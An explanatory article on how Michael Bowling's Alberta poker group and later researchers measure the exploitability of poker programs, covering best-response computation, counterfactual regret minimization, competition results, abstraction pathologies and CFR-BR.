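# Michael Bowling's work on measuring the exploitability of poker AI

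## What is exploitability, and how does it differ from winning matches?

Exploitability measures how much a strategy for a two-player game loses, on average, to an opponent who knows that strategy completely and plays the best possible reply. Researchers who build poker programs use it alongside match results, which show how a program does against a particular opponent rather than the most damaging one possible.

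Much of the work on measuring exploitability in poker comes from the University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group, led by computing science professor Michael Bowling. Amii, the Alberta AI institute where Bowling is a fellow, says he is best known for his work on poker. His university homepage lists Michael Johanson, Kevin Waugh and Dave Schnizlein among his former graduate students, and Martin Zinkevich and Viliam Lisý among his former postdoctoral researchers. All five co-wrote papers that the measurements are based on.

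### Two-player hold'em

The game is two-player Texas hold'em, often called heads-up hold'em. Before the deal, each player makes a forced bet. The dealer pays the small blind, and the other player pays the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards, which both players can use, come next, then a fourth and then a fifth, with a round of betting after each deal, making four rounds in all. On each turn, a player can fold (give up the hand and the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the player with the better five-card hand, drawn from private and public cards together, wins the pot.

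In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet and cap the number of bets in a round. In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of decision points in the limit game at 3.19 × 10¹⁴. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) gives 10¹⁶⁰ for the no-limit game in the form that researchers play.

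In two-player limit hold'em, players swap seats after every hand because the dealer has a significant advantage, as Bowling and colleagues proved.

### From strategy to exploitability

A strategy gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. A situation is defined by what the player can see, which is their private cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Two deals that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards are the same situation, so the strategy must give the same action probabilities in both.

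A best response is the strategy that wins the most on average against one fixed strategy. The player using it knows the opponent's strategy but not the opponent's cards. If the opponent bluffs with a certain weak hand one time in five, the player takes that frequency into account but cannot tell whether a particular bet is a bluff.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In such a game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and plays equally often from each seat is guaranteed to at least tie on average, even against a best response.

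Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. For a single seat, it is the difference between what perfect play would earn there and what the strategy earns there against a best response. This is awkward to compute directly, because in a large game nobody knows what perfect play would earn. Alternating seats removes the problem. Whatever the first seat is worth to a perfect player, the second seat is worth the same amount with the sign reversed, and the two cancel. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, therefore define the exploitability of a program as

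exploitability = ½ × (what a best response wins against the program's first-seat strategy + what a best response wins against its second-seat strategy)

or, in symbols, ε(σ) = ½ [u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) + u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂)]. Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the program's strategies in the two seats, b₂(σ₁) is the best response to σ₁ from the second seat, b₁(σ₂) is the best response to σ₂ from the first, and u₁ and u₂ are the average winnings of the player in each seat.

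Suppose, for illustration, that a perfect player wins 9 chips a hand as dealer and loses 9 in the other seat, while a program playing against best responses loses 1 chip a hand as dealer and 19 in the other seat. The program does 10 chips a hand worse than the perfect player in each seat, so its exploitability is 10. Averaging the program's two losses also gives 10, because the perfect player's win and loss cancel out.

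In rock-paper-scissors with one point at stake per round, a player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This player gains an average of 0.25 points per round against someone who always plays scissors, because rock wins half the rounds and paper loses a quarter. The same player loses an average of 0.25 against someone who always plays paper, because rock loses half the rounds and scissors wins only a quarter.

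| Strategy | Against always rock | Against always paper | Against always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

Always playing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy player, whose exploitability is therefore 0.25. The equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. It breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always chooses scissors. In a tournament full of scissors players, the rock-heavy strategy would finish ahead of the equilibrium strategy.

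### The unit

Poker researchers state winnings and exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). A player who folds every hand loses the small blind (500) in one seat and the big blind (1,000) in the other, an average of 750 mbb/h. A program with an exploitability above 750 would therefore do better, in the worst case, by folding every hand. Johanson and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that a strong professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

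### How researchers built the programs

Hold'em was too large to solve directly, so most of the leading teams of the period solved a smaller game and played its solution in the real one. Johanson describes the steps as abstraction, solving and translation.

An abstraction is a smaller model of the game. Card abstraction puts similar hands into one "bucket", and the program plays every hand in the bucket identically. In *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI*, Gibson (2012), a member of the Alberta group, describes the group's competition program and gives the example of a pair of aces and a pair of kings, which are both so strong that one might want to play them in much the same way. No-limit programs also need a betting abstraction, which keeps only a few bet sizes, such as a bet equal to the pot and a bet of all remaining chips.

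Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues sorted hands in limit hold'em by the expected square of their final chance of winning in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Squaring gives higher scores to hands whose outcome depends more on later cards. Of two hands that each win half the time, one certain to end with a 50% chance of winning scores 0.25, while one equally likely to end as a sure winner or a sure loser scores 0.5. The team divided the hands into ten equal buckets in the first round, then split each bucket into ten in every later round. The resulting model had about 57 million decision points, and the full game has more than five million times as many.

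The same paper introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to solve such models. CFR is a self-play algorithm that approaches a Nash equilibrium of the game it is run on. Two copies of a player play each other repeatedly. At every decision point, the algorithm keeps a running total for each action, called its regret, of how much better the player would have done by always taking that action there. The regret is "counterfactual" because the algorithm weights each result by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would have led to that point if the player had been trying to reach it.

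In the next round, the player picks actions in proportion to their positive regret. If raising has a regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −2, the player raises 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among them at random.

In CFR, the average strategy over all rounds approaches equilibrium, though the strategy in any single round may be poor. Zinkevich and colleagues proved an upper bound on average regret that shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of rounds. Once both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from the average strategies. CFR's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of decision points, which let the team solve models a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

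After that, playing is quick. Gibson describes a program that looks up each action in a stored table and calculates nothing during the match. In no-limit hold'em, the program also needs a translation, a rule that maps a bet missing from its abstraction onto one that the abstraction includes. For instance, if an opponent bets three quarters of the pot, the program might respond as if the bet were the whole pot.

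Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR on their largest model for two billion rounds. Within the model, the resulting strategy's exploitability was 2.2 mbb/h, which is close to perfect, but that figure assumes an opponent confined to the same buckets. A real opponent can tell aces from kings, and the calculation put no limit on how much such an opponent might win.

### What a competition can measure

Researchers could not compute exploitability in the real game, so they made their programs play each other, mainly at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The organisers' first difficulty was luck, since a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb/h, according to Bowling and colleagues. After a million hands, the standard error of the average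 is 5,000 divided by 1,000, or 5 mbb/h, so an edge of 10 mbb/h is only just distinguishable from chance.

The competition reduced the noise with duplicate matches. The University of Alberta's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips* explains that the programs played every series of deals twice, with their sides swapped and memories wiped before the second time, so each got the good cards once.

Even statistically solid results, though, need not rank programs consistently. Littman and Zinkevich, in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, report the outcome of the first bankroll event, in which each of four programs played 40,000 hands against each of the others and the program with the highest total winnings took first place. BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 527 mbb/h, Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1,168, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 190. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and chance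 is an unlikely explanation because the smallest margin is more than six times its standard deviation.

BluffBot finished second and Teddy last, 557 mbb/h apart. Removing Monash BPP from the results puts Teddy slightly ahead, at −109 mbb/h to BluffBot's −120, although neither program changed. Teddy's lead is too small to mean much, but most of the original gap came from how much each program had won or lost against Monash BPP, a weak opponent.

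The winner also depends on the scoring rule, and in later years the competition used two for each game. The total bankroll event rewarded the largest winnings across the whole field, while the instant runoff repeatedly eliminated the biggest loser and recalculated the results until one program remained. Gibson points out that the runoff favours equilibrium play, because a program that never loses on average is never eliminated. The bankroll event favours programs that take the most from weak opponents, even if they take risks to do it. The University of Alberta (2010) reported that PULPO won the 2010 limit bankroll event and Rockhopper won the limit runoff. In 2012 the Alberta group's no-limit program, Hyperborean, lost no one-on-one matches and won the runoff, but came second on total bankroll. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* attributes the bankroll winner's success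 to the chips it took from some of the weaker entries.

Match results give only a lower bound on a program's exploitability. A best response wins at least as much as any actual opponent, so a program that loses 50 mbb/h to some opponent has an exploitability of at least 50, though the true figure may be higher. Zinkevich and colleagues could measure part of this gap for two programs. PsOpti4, a version of an earlier Alberta program, lost at most 55 mbb/h to any program in their round of matches, but the team had calculated strategies that won 175 from it. Another program, S2298, lost at most 36 in the matches, but 52.5 to a purpose-built counter-strategy. These larger losses are also only lower bounds, since a stronger counter-strategy might exist.

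Match results give no information about the exploitability of a program that beats every opponent. The strategy from the largest CFR model beat all five of its opponents in those matches, so the results put a lower bound of zero on its exploitability, the same as for a perfect player. Adding more opponents of the same kind might not have helped much. Many of the leading entrants used the same approach, and all of them could easily have failed to exploit a weakness that came from it. How much the program would lose to a best response remained unknown until 2011, when Johanson and colleagues made the first exact measurements of competitive programs in the full limit game.

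## How exploitable were the best limit hold'em programs?

Seven programs from the 2010 competition would have lost between 135 and 422 mbb/h to a best response. Johanson and colleagues computed these figures with an algorithm that finds a best response in the full game of limit hold'em.

The size of limit hold'em made exploitability difficult to measure. The game has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. It has far fewer decision points, because a state includes both players' private cards and a decision point includes only those of the player to act. The usual method visits every state once, which would take ten years at three billion states a second.

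### Computing a best response

The usual method works backwards from the ends of the game. At a showdown, for each hand the best responder could hold, it goes through every hand the opponent could hold and multiplies what the responder would win or lose by the probability that the opponent's strategy would have led there with those cards. The sum of these products is the value of the showdown to the responder with that hand. The method then works back through the betting. At the responder's turns it keeps the action with the highest value, and at the opponent's turns and the deals it adds up the values of the branches, which already include their probabilities. The total at the start of the game is what a best response wins from that seat.

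Johanson and colleagues sped this up in four ways, none of which changes the answer.

The largest saving came from reordering the calculation. Two cards from a deck of 52 make 1,326 possible private hands, and the usual method looks up the opponent's strategy separately for each hand the responder might hold. But the opponent cannot see the responder's cards, so the chance that they would raise with a pair of nines is the same whatever the responder holds. The faster algorithm therefore moves through public states, which contain only the betting and the public cards. On the way down the game tree, it tracks how likely the opponent would be to have played this way with each possible hand. On the way back up, it tracks the value of each hand the responder might hold, and at the responder's turns it picks the best action for each hand separately. Each lookup can then be used for up to 1,326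 hands, which saves time because a strategy may fill many gigabytes of disk and be slow to read. The team estimated that this change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

The team also found a quicker way to score showdowns. Once all five public cards are on the table, a player could hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every hand with every other takes more than a million comparisons. Because the result depends only on which hand ranks higher, the algorithm instead sorts the hands by strength and works up the list, adjusting running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker or stronger. If the opponent's hand is weaker with probability 0.5, equal with probability 0.1 and stronger with probability 0.4, and each player has put in four big blinds, the responder's hand is worth 4 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.4 big blinds.

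These totals need a correction because the opponent cannot hold a card that the responder has. If the responder holds the ace of spades and the king of hearts, the algorithm subtracts the probability of every opposing hand that contains the ace of spades, then the probability of every opposing hand that contains the king of hearts. This twice subtracts the probability of the hand with both cards, so the algorithm adds it back once. Scoring showdowns this way is 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands.

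Many deals differ only in their suits. A two of hearts is worth the same as a two of spades until later cards favour one suit, so the algorithm evaluates one deal from each equivalent group and multiplies the result by the size of the group. The second round has 22,100 possible sets of three public cards, but only 1,755 if sets that match after renaming the suits are counted once. This grouping makes the tree of public states 21.5 times smaller. It is valid only if the program under test also plays equivalent hands identically.

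The last change was to split the work between processors. Seven sequences of first-round betting lead to a second round, and each can be followed by any of the 1,755 sets of public cards. That makes 12,285 problems for each seat, or 24,570 in all, and each can be solved independently in about four and a half minutes. The whole calculation would take 76 days on one processor but takes just over a day on 72.

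The calculation doesn't sample hands, so luck plays no part and the result is exact apart from rounding errors. The team first measured some trivial strategies. A player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/h, and one who always raises for 3,698 mbb/h. The second figure matches one that a poker forum member worked out independently in 2007.

### The 2010 programs and Polaris

Johanson and colleagues then measured the exploitability of entries from the 2010 competition, with the cooperation of the programs' developers. The Alberta group had two versions of its program Hyperborean, one for each scoring rule.

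| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, runoff version | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

All seven programs were much less exploitable than a player who folds every hand. But against a worst-case opponent, even the best would have lost more than two and a half times the 50 mbb/h that a strong professional aims to win.

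Match results gave little idea of these differences in exploitability. Rockhopper, the runoff winner, was more exploitable than three of the other programs in the table. It beat the runoff version of Hyperborean by 3 mbb/h, but its 1 mbb/h lead over the other Hyperborean was too small to distinguish from a tie. It beat GGValuta by 7 mbb/h and PULPO by 9, although a best response would have won 237 from GGValuta and 399 from PULPO.

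PULPO, the bankroll winner, was the second most exploitable program in the table and the only one not designed to approximate an equilibrium. It always took the same action in the same situation, which made it easier to exploit in principle but let it win more from weak opponents.

The team also measured Polaris, the Alberta program that beat world-class professionals in the summer of 2008. *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* (Waugh, 2009) describes that match as the first in which a program beat human professionals at poker by a statistically significant margin. The exploitability of Polaris's five component strategies nonetheless ranged from 227 to 264 mbb/h, so a best response to any one of them would have won more than four times a professional's target.

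### How hard is the weakness to find?

Calculating a best response requires Polaris's complete strategy, which the professionals did not have. Johanson and colleagues concede that an opponent without it would be unlikely to win as much as their figures suggest.

Three members of the Alberta group, Davis, Burch and Bowling, developed this objection in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (2014), pointing out that exploitability does not measure how hard the worst case is to find. Suppose one program loses 300 mbb/h to anyone who raises at the first opportunity, while another loses that much only to an opponent who follows one particular strategy in every situation. Both have an exploitability of 300 mbb/h, but an opponent learning during a match would be far more likely to beat the first program. Even an opponent with a copy of a program's strategy would probably lack the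 time to compute a best response during play.

Waugh had already examined how well exploitability predicts tournament results in Leduc hold'em, a toy game with a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Players bet once after receiving one private card each, and again after one public card is dealt. The game is small enough to solve exactly. Waugh played 25 strategies against each other. One was an equilibrium of the full game, and the rest were solutions to simplified models of it.

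Less exploitable strategies had only a slight tendency to place higher. The correlation between exploitability and final rank was 0.15 under the bankroll rule and 0.30 under the runoff rule, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The equilibrium won the runoff but came fourth on bankroll. Folding every hand has an exploitability of 500, yet a strategy with an exploitability of 620 came twelfth on bankroll, while one with 242 came 23rd.

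The twelfth-placed strategy distinguished between jacks, queens and kings, but its designers modeled an opponent who treated all three as the same. It played its own cards sensibly but was vulnerable to opponents who distinguished between the cards. The strategy in 23rd place treated its own cards as the same and was designed for an opponent who could tell them apart, so it was cautious but made many plain mistakes.

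Waugh argues that such mistakes decide tournaments between programs of this kind, because none of them adapts to exploit an opponent. To measure them, Waugh calculated how much each strategy would lose to the equilibrium strategy that did best against it. The twelfth-placed strategy would lose 100 and the 23rd-placed one 171, so they rank in the same order as in the tournament. Across the whole pool, this measure followed the tournament rankings much more closely than exploitability did.

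The pool was small and some of its strategies were deliberately crude, but a similar pattern appears in limit hold'em. In *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014) built 12 strategies from models that grouped hands into 5, 8 or 12 buckets in each round. They varied the number of buckets separately for the program's own cards and the opponent's. In three of the strategies, the opponent played the full game during training, using CFR-BR, a variant of CFR. They computed each strategy's exploitability with the 2011 algorithm and played 200 million hands between each pair. The table gives seven of the 12, with their average results against the nine strategies trained with ordinary CFR.

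| Buckets for own cards | Buckets for opponent's cards | Average match result (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −16.2 | 317 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.3 | 313 |
| 12 | 12 | 15.8 | 289 |
| 12 | 8 | 18.9 | 379 |
| 12 | 5 | 19.0 | 436 |
| 5 | 12 | −19.7 | 234 |
| 12 | Full game | −11.5 | 87 |

Adding detail on both sides improved both match results and exploitability, while adding it on only one side improved one and worsened the other. With 12 buckets for its own cards, a program did better in matches when its model opponent was cruder, but it became more exploitable. The strategy with the best match results was also the most exploitable of the 12 strategies. The least exploitable, at 87 mbb/h, lost narrowly to the simplest symmetric strategy, which was exploitable for 317 mbb/h.

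Exploitability therefore poorly predicts the results of one-on-one play among programs like these, which do not adapt to their opponents. Neither experiment included an opponent that searched for weaknesses.

### Testing against opponents of graded strength

Davis and colleagues proposed to fill that gap with a range of opponents that try to exploit a strategy with varying skill. Their term for such an opponent is a response function, a rule f that takes a strategy σ and returns a strategy to play against it. The score of σ is what it earns against that reply:

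v_f(σ) = u(σ, f(σ))

where u is the average winnings of the player using σ. If f returns the same strategy whatever σ is, the score is an ordinary match result. If f returns a best response, the score measures the worst case, as exploitability does. Response functions between these extremes show how much skill an opponent needs before a weakness starts to cost the player money.

The team also adapted CFR to find strategies that score well on this measure. In each round of their algorithm, CFR-f, one player updates its strategy as in CFR, and the other plays f's reply to it. They proved that the average strategy approaches the highest possible score if f's reply to a strategy always earns at least as much against that strategy as f's reply to any other strategy would.

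For their experiment in Leduc hold'em, the team used an opponent based on UCT, a search method that plays sample games against a strategy and increasingly tries the actions that have worked best. With no sample games, the opponent plays at random, and it approaches a best response as the number of games grows. UCT does not satisfy the condition in the proof, so the team had no guarantee that the training would work.

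The researchers trained strategies against UCT opponents that used various numbers of samples, including 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Each strategy earned more than a near-perfect equilibrium did against UCT opponents that used no more samples than the one it had trained against. The trained strategies were highly exploitable, but they lost only a small amount to the equilibrium in direct play. UCT opponents that used far more samples than those in training did exploit them.

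The experiment supports the claim that two highly exploitable strategies can differ in how hard they are to beat. However, the method requires the designer to guess how capable future opponents will be, and a strategy trained for weak opponents may fail against a strong one. Exploitability requires no such guess because it is measured against the strongest possible opponent.

### Exact exploitability as a benchmark

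Researchers still use exact exploitability to compare methods for learning to play games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the usual evaluations had made progress hard to judge. Many teams measured exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, where a program can learn a precise strategy for the few situations that keep recurring. Others held matches in large games, where every team chooses its own opponents and results can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

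Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five larger games, including versions of Liar's Dice and of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million decision points, and one measurement takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. This makes it feasible to test thousands of programs, which it wasn't when each measurement took 76 processor-days.

They used it to test a common belief about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions to earn more, had a reputation for failing in these games unless researchers added techniques from game theory. Over 7,000 training runs, three standard policy gradient methods matched or beat the more elaborate algorithms, including one based on CFR. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking. They also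 say that in complex games, programs with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice, a more favourable view of the measure than Davis and colleagues took.

Later work also measures exploitability where possible. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their new training method lowers exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with carefully tuned alternatives in mid-sized games. For larger games, including no-limit hold'em, they rely on matches against established programs. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, designed long games in which exploitability can still be measured. A player makes each move of a small card game by steering through a grid to a particular square. The researchers can convert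 the resulting behaviour back into a strategy for the card game and compute that strategy's exploitability.

Exploitability can also show whether a reference strategy is sound enough to judge other players against. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compared three language models' decisions in five small games with those of a reference strategy. A best response to that strategy could gain at most 0.013% of the largest payoff, so the strategy is very close to perfect play.

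When a game is too large for an exact measure of exploitability, some researchers train opponents to attack a finished program and report the most that any of them wins. Holeček and Lisý (2026) did this in *NashDreamer* to test a method in which programs practise partly inside a learned model of the game. They trained ten attackers for each seat and added together the best result from each seat. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the attackers won an average of 0.168 points from programs trained with the new method and 0.356 from those trained without it, though results varied widely between training runs. Direct matches between the two kinds of program showed no difference. Holeček and Lisý trust the attackers' results more than matches against a single opponent, although the attackers' winnings are only lower bounds on how much the programs could lose.

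## Does solving a more detailed model make a program less exploitable?

Poker researchers long assumed that solving a closer model of the game would give a strategy that was harder to exploit, so they solved the largest model their computers could handle. Competition results seemed to support them, since Waugh notes that, roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest model had won every year. Waugh also notes that several papers had stated the assumption but none had questioned it.

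Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, showed that solving a more detailed model does not always make a program less exploitable. They compared each abstraction with its refinements. A refinement keeps every distinction and action of the original model and adds more, for example by splitting a bucket of hands in two or allowing another bet size. The program can therefore play every strategy it could play before, plus some new ones. But solving a model means finding two strategies that are in equilibrium with each other, and these may not include the safest strategy available. The program's strategy is safe only against an opponent with the model's limitations.

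### When more detail must help

The team proved that refinement never makes a program more exploitable if the opponent in the model plays the full, unabstracted game. In that case, the solution guarantees the program an average of

max over σ₁ in S₁ of [ min over σ₂ in S₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ]

where S₁ is the set of strategies that the program's abstraction allows, S₂ is the set of all opposing strategies in the full game, and u₁ is the program's average winnings. For each of its own strategies, the program considers the most damaging reply, then picks the strategy that does best against that reply. Refining the program's abstraction adds strategies to S₁, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be lower. If the model also restricts the opponent, the minimum leaves out some replies that a real opponent could make, and the proof no longer works.

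In 2009 the result had little practical use, because a model of hold'em with even one unabstracted player was too large to solve. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a similar theorem for a more recent way of describing card abstractions.

### A small example

Waugh and colleagues used a simple game to show how a more detailed model can produce a more exploitable strategy. One player picks row A or B while the other picks column a, b, c or d, and the column player pays the row player the number where the row and column meet.

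| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player picks B with probability p, the average payment is 7 against column a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. In the full game, the lowest of these is always c or d. Picking B more often lowers the payment against c and raises it against d, so the best guarantee comes where the two are equal. Solving 8 − 3p = 6p gives p = 8/9, which guarantees the row player an average of 5.33.

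In a model with only columns a and b, column a always gives a payoff of 7, and column b gives at least 7 whenever p is 5/8 or more, so every p from 5/8 to 1 is a solution. The worst of these in the full game is p = 5/8, which guarantees only 6 × 5/8 = 3.75. The true equilibrium, p = 8/9, is also a solution of the model.

Adding column c makes the model more accurate, but the row player now has to balance b against c. Solving 2 + 8p = 8 − 3p gives p = 6/11, the only solution. In the full game, a column player who picks d can limit this strategy's payoff to 6 × 6/11 = 3.27, which is worse than for any solution of the smaller model.

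| Columns in the model | Solution (probability of B) | Guarantee in the model | Guarantee in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Column c gives the row player a reason to pick A more often, because A earns 8 against c and B earns only 5. Column d is a reason not to, because A earns nothing against it, but the model lacks d.

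Giving the row player more options can also make its strategy more exploitable. In a model with only row B and column c, the row player must pick B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the model also includes row A, the row player always picks A instead, because it earns 8 against c. In the full game, an opponent would respond with d, and the row player would get 0.

### Leduc hold'em

Waugh and colleagues found the same effect in Leduc hold'em, the six-card game described above, using the kinds of abstraction that researchers applied to full hold'em. They measured exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so the numbers in this part can't be compared with figures in mbb/h. They tested only the strategy of the player who acts first.

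In the limit version, the models varied in which private cards each player could tell apart. After the public card appeared, an abstracted player also knew whether it paired their private card. The figures below come from the team's corrected tables.

| Private cards the program can tell apart | Private cards the modelled opponent can tell apart | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 755.8 |
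| Kings from the rest | Kings from the rest | 272.2 |
| All three ranks | All three ranks | 359.9 |
| None | Opponent plays the full game | 219.3 |
| Kings from the rest | Opponent plays the full game | 69.0 |
| All three ranks | Opponent plays the full game | 55.2 |

Treating jacks and queens as the same card for both players gave an exploitability of 272.2, and telling them apart raised it to 359.9. When the program trained against an unabstracted opponent, each added distinction lowered exploitability, as the theorem requires. A program that could not distinguish between its possible cards until the public card was dealt had an exploitability of 219.3, lower than that of a program that could tell all three ranks apart but had trained against an abstracted opponent.

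A model can have many equilibria, so the solver might have found an unusually exploitable one. To check, the team calculated the least exploitable equilibrium of each model. For the model that separates all three ranks, that equilibrium had an exploitability of 357.7, still well above 272.2. The choice of equilibrium mattered more in other models. When the program played the full game and its modelled opponent could only tell jacks from other cards, the solver's strategy had an exploitability of 345.7, compared with 232.9 for the least exploitable equilibrium.

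The researchers gave each player 12 chips in the no-limit version and varied the bet sizes in the model. A small bet is one chip in that version and two in the limit version.

| Bets in the model | Both players restricted | Only the program restricted |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Pot, twice the pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
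| Half the pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

Adding a pot-sized bet to the all-in model raised exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3. Also adding a bet of twice the pot brought it down only to 255.4, while adding a half-pot bet instead lowered it to 185.4. Nearly all of this exploitability came from training against an opponent with too few bet sizes, rather than from the program's own lack of them. The right-hand column shows that a program that could bet only all its chips was almost unexploitable if it had trained against an opponent who could bet any of the 12 sizes in the full game.

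Waugh and colleagues had not designed the game or the abstractions to produce these results. Pathologies were common in Leduc hold'em, so the researchers expected them to be common in larger poker games too.

### The test in limit hold'em

The exact calculation of 2011 allowed Johanson and colleagues to test that prediction in limit hold'em. They measured more than three dozen strategies and found that those from larger abstractions were consistently less exploitable. This held for the Alberta group's competition programs over four years and for four methods of grouping hands, although the gains shrank as the abstractions grew.

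These results count against the prediction, but they cover only part of it. In the tests that used a single method of grouping hands, only two comparisons were strict refinements, in which the larger model splits the buckets of the smaller one. One model split each of five buckets in two, and another did the same with six. Exploitability fell slightly in both cases. The models also kept every bet that limit hold'em allows, so the tests gave no evidence about the effect of leaving out bet sizes, which no-limit programs have to do. The 12-strategy experiment described earlier also showed that adding detail for only one of the two players can raise exploitability in limit hold'em.

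More recent papers treat pathologies as uncommon but possible. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) describes finer abstractions as typically better but sometimes worse. *KrwEmd* (2025), on grouping poker hands, states that a finer abstraction is not strictly guaranteed to be better.

### Overfitting and altered payoffs

The 2011 measurements also showed, surprisingly, that running CFR for longer could make a program more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues ran it on two models of equal size and measured the strategies along the way. Exploitability kept falling within the model, but in the real game it dropped quickly and then rose slowly for the rest of the run. The team compared this to overfitting in machine learning, where a system keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

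In a later run on the same two models, each with about 57 million decision points, exploitability in the real game fell early in training and then rose. With the first model, it reached a low of 277 mbb/h after about 45 minutes on 48 processors, then climbed to 305. With the second, it fell to 241 within an hour and ended at 289. The small matrix game suggests that this probably happens because early training removes mistakes that would lose money against anyone, while later training increasingly adapts the strategy to an opponent who cannot make some of the replies allowed in the real game.

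The Alberta group produced four of the strategies in Polaris, the program that beat professionals in 2008, by solving models with slightly altered payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for winning a hand. The changes were meant to encourage aggressive play, which poker players believe does well against weak opponents. All four strategies were slightly less exploitable than strategies from the same models with normal payoffs. The 7% bonus, for example, lowered exploitability from 235 to 227 mbb/h. The team had expected the opposite, because the strategies were solutions to the wrong game.

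Johanson and colleagues then tried bonuses from −25% to 25% in another model. Exploitability was 267.2 with no bonus and 261.2 with a bonus of 4%. They suggested that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors that abstraction causes, but they did not establish why exploitability fell.

Both findings mean that a model can contain strategies that are less exploitable than its equilibrium. The next step was to search directly for the least exploitable one.

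### Training against an unabstracted opponent

In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) found a way to use the 2009 theorem in full-sized limit hold'em. Their algorithm, CFR-BR, trains an abstracted player against an unabstracted opponent that plays a best response. It approaches the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can express.

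Ordinary CFR would need 140 terabytes of memory for an unabstracted opponent, because it stores a running regret for every action at every decision point. A best responder doesn't need these records because it always picks the best reply to the program's current strategy. It therefore never has any regret, and the proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium still applies. But calculating one full best response took 76 processor-days, and training requires many of them.

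The team therefore calculated the best response one small piece at a time. In the version they found most efficient, each training step deals one set of the first four public cards. The algorithm works out the opponent's best play for the last two betting rounds with those cards, updates the program's strategy, and then discards the opponent's. In the first two rounds, which are a tiny part of the game, the opponent learns by CFR instead. This cut the memory needed for the opponent to about one gigabyte.

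The researchers first checked the method in a two-round version of hold'em that is small enough to solve with an unabstracted opponent. When both players used a coarse abstraction, ordinary CFR produced a strategy with an exploitability of 144 mbb/h. When the opponent was unabstracted, CFR and CFR-BR both reached 81 mbb/h.

In full limit hold'em, CFR-BR made programs much safer without making their models any larger.

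| Model | Decision points | Exploitability with CFR (mbb/h) | Exploitability with CFR-BR (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets for each round | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets in later rounds | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean's 2011 model | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

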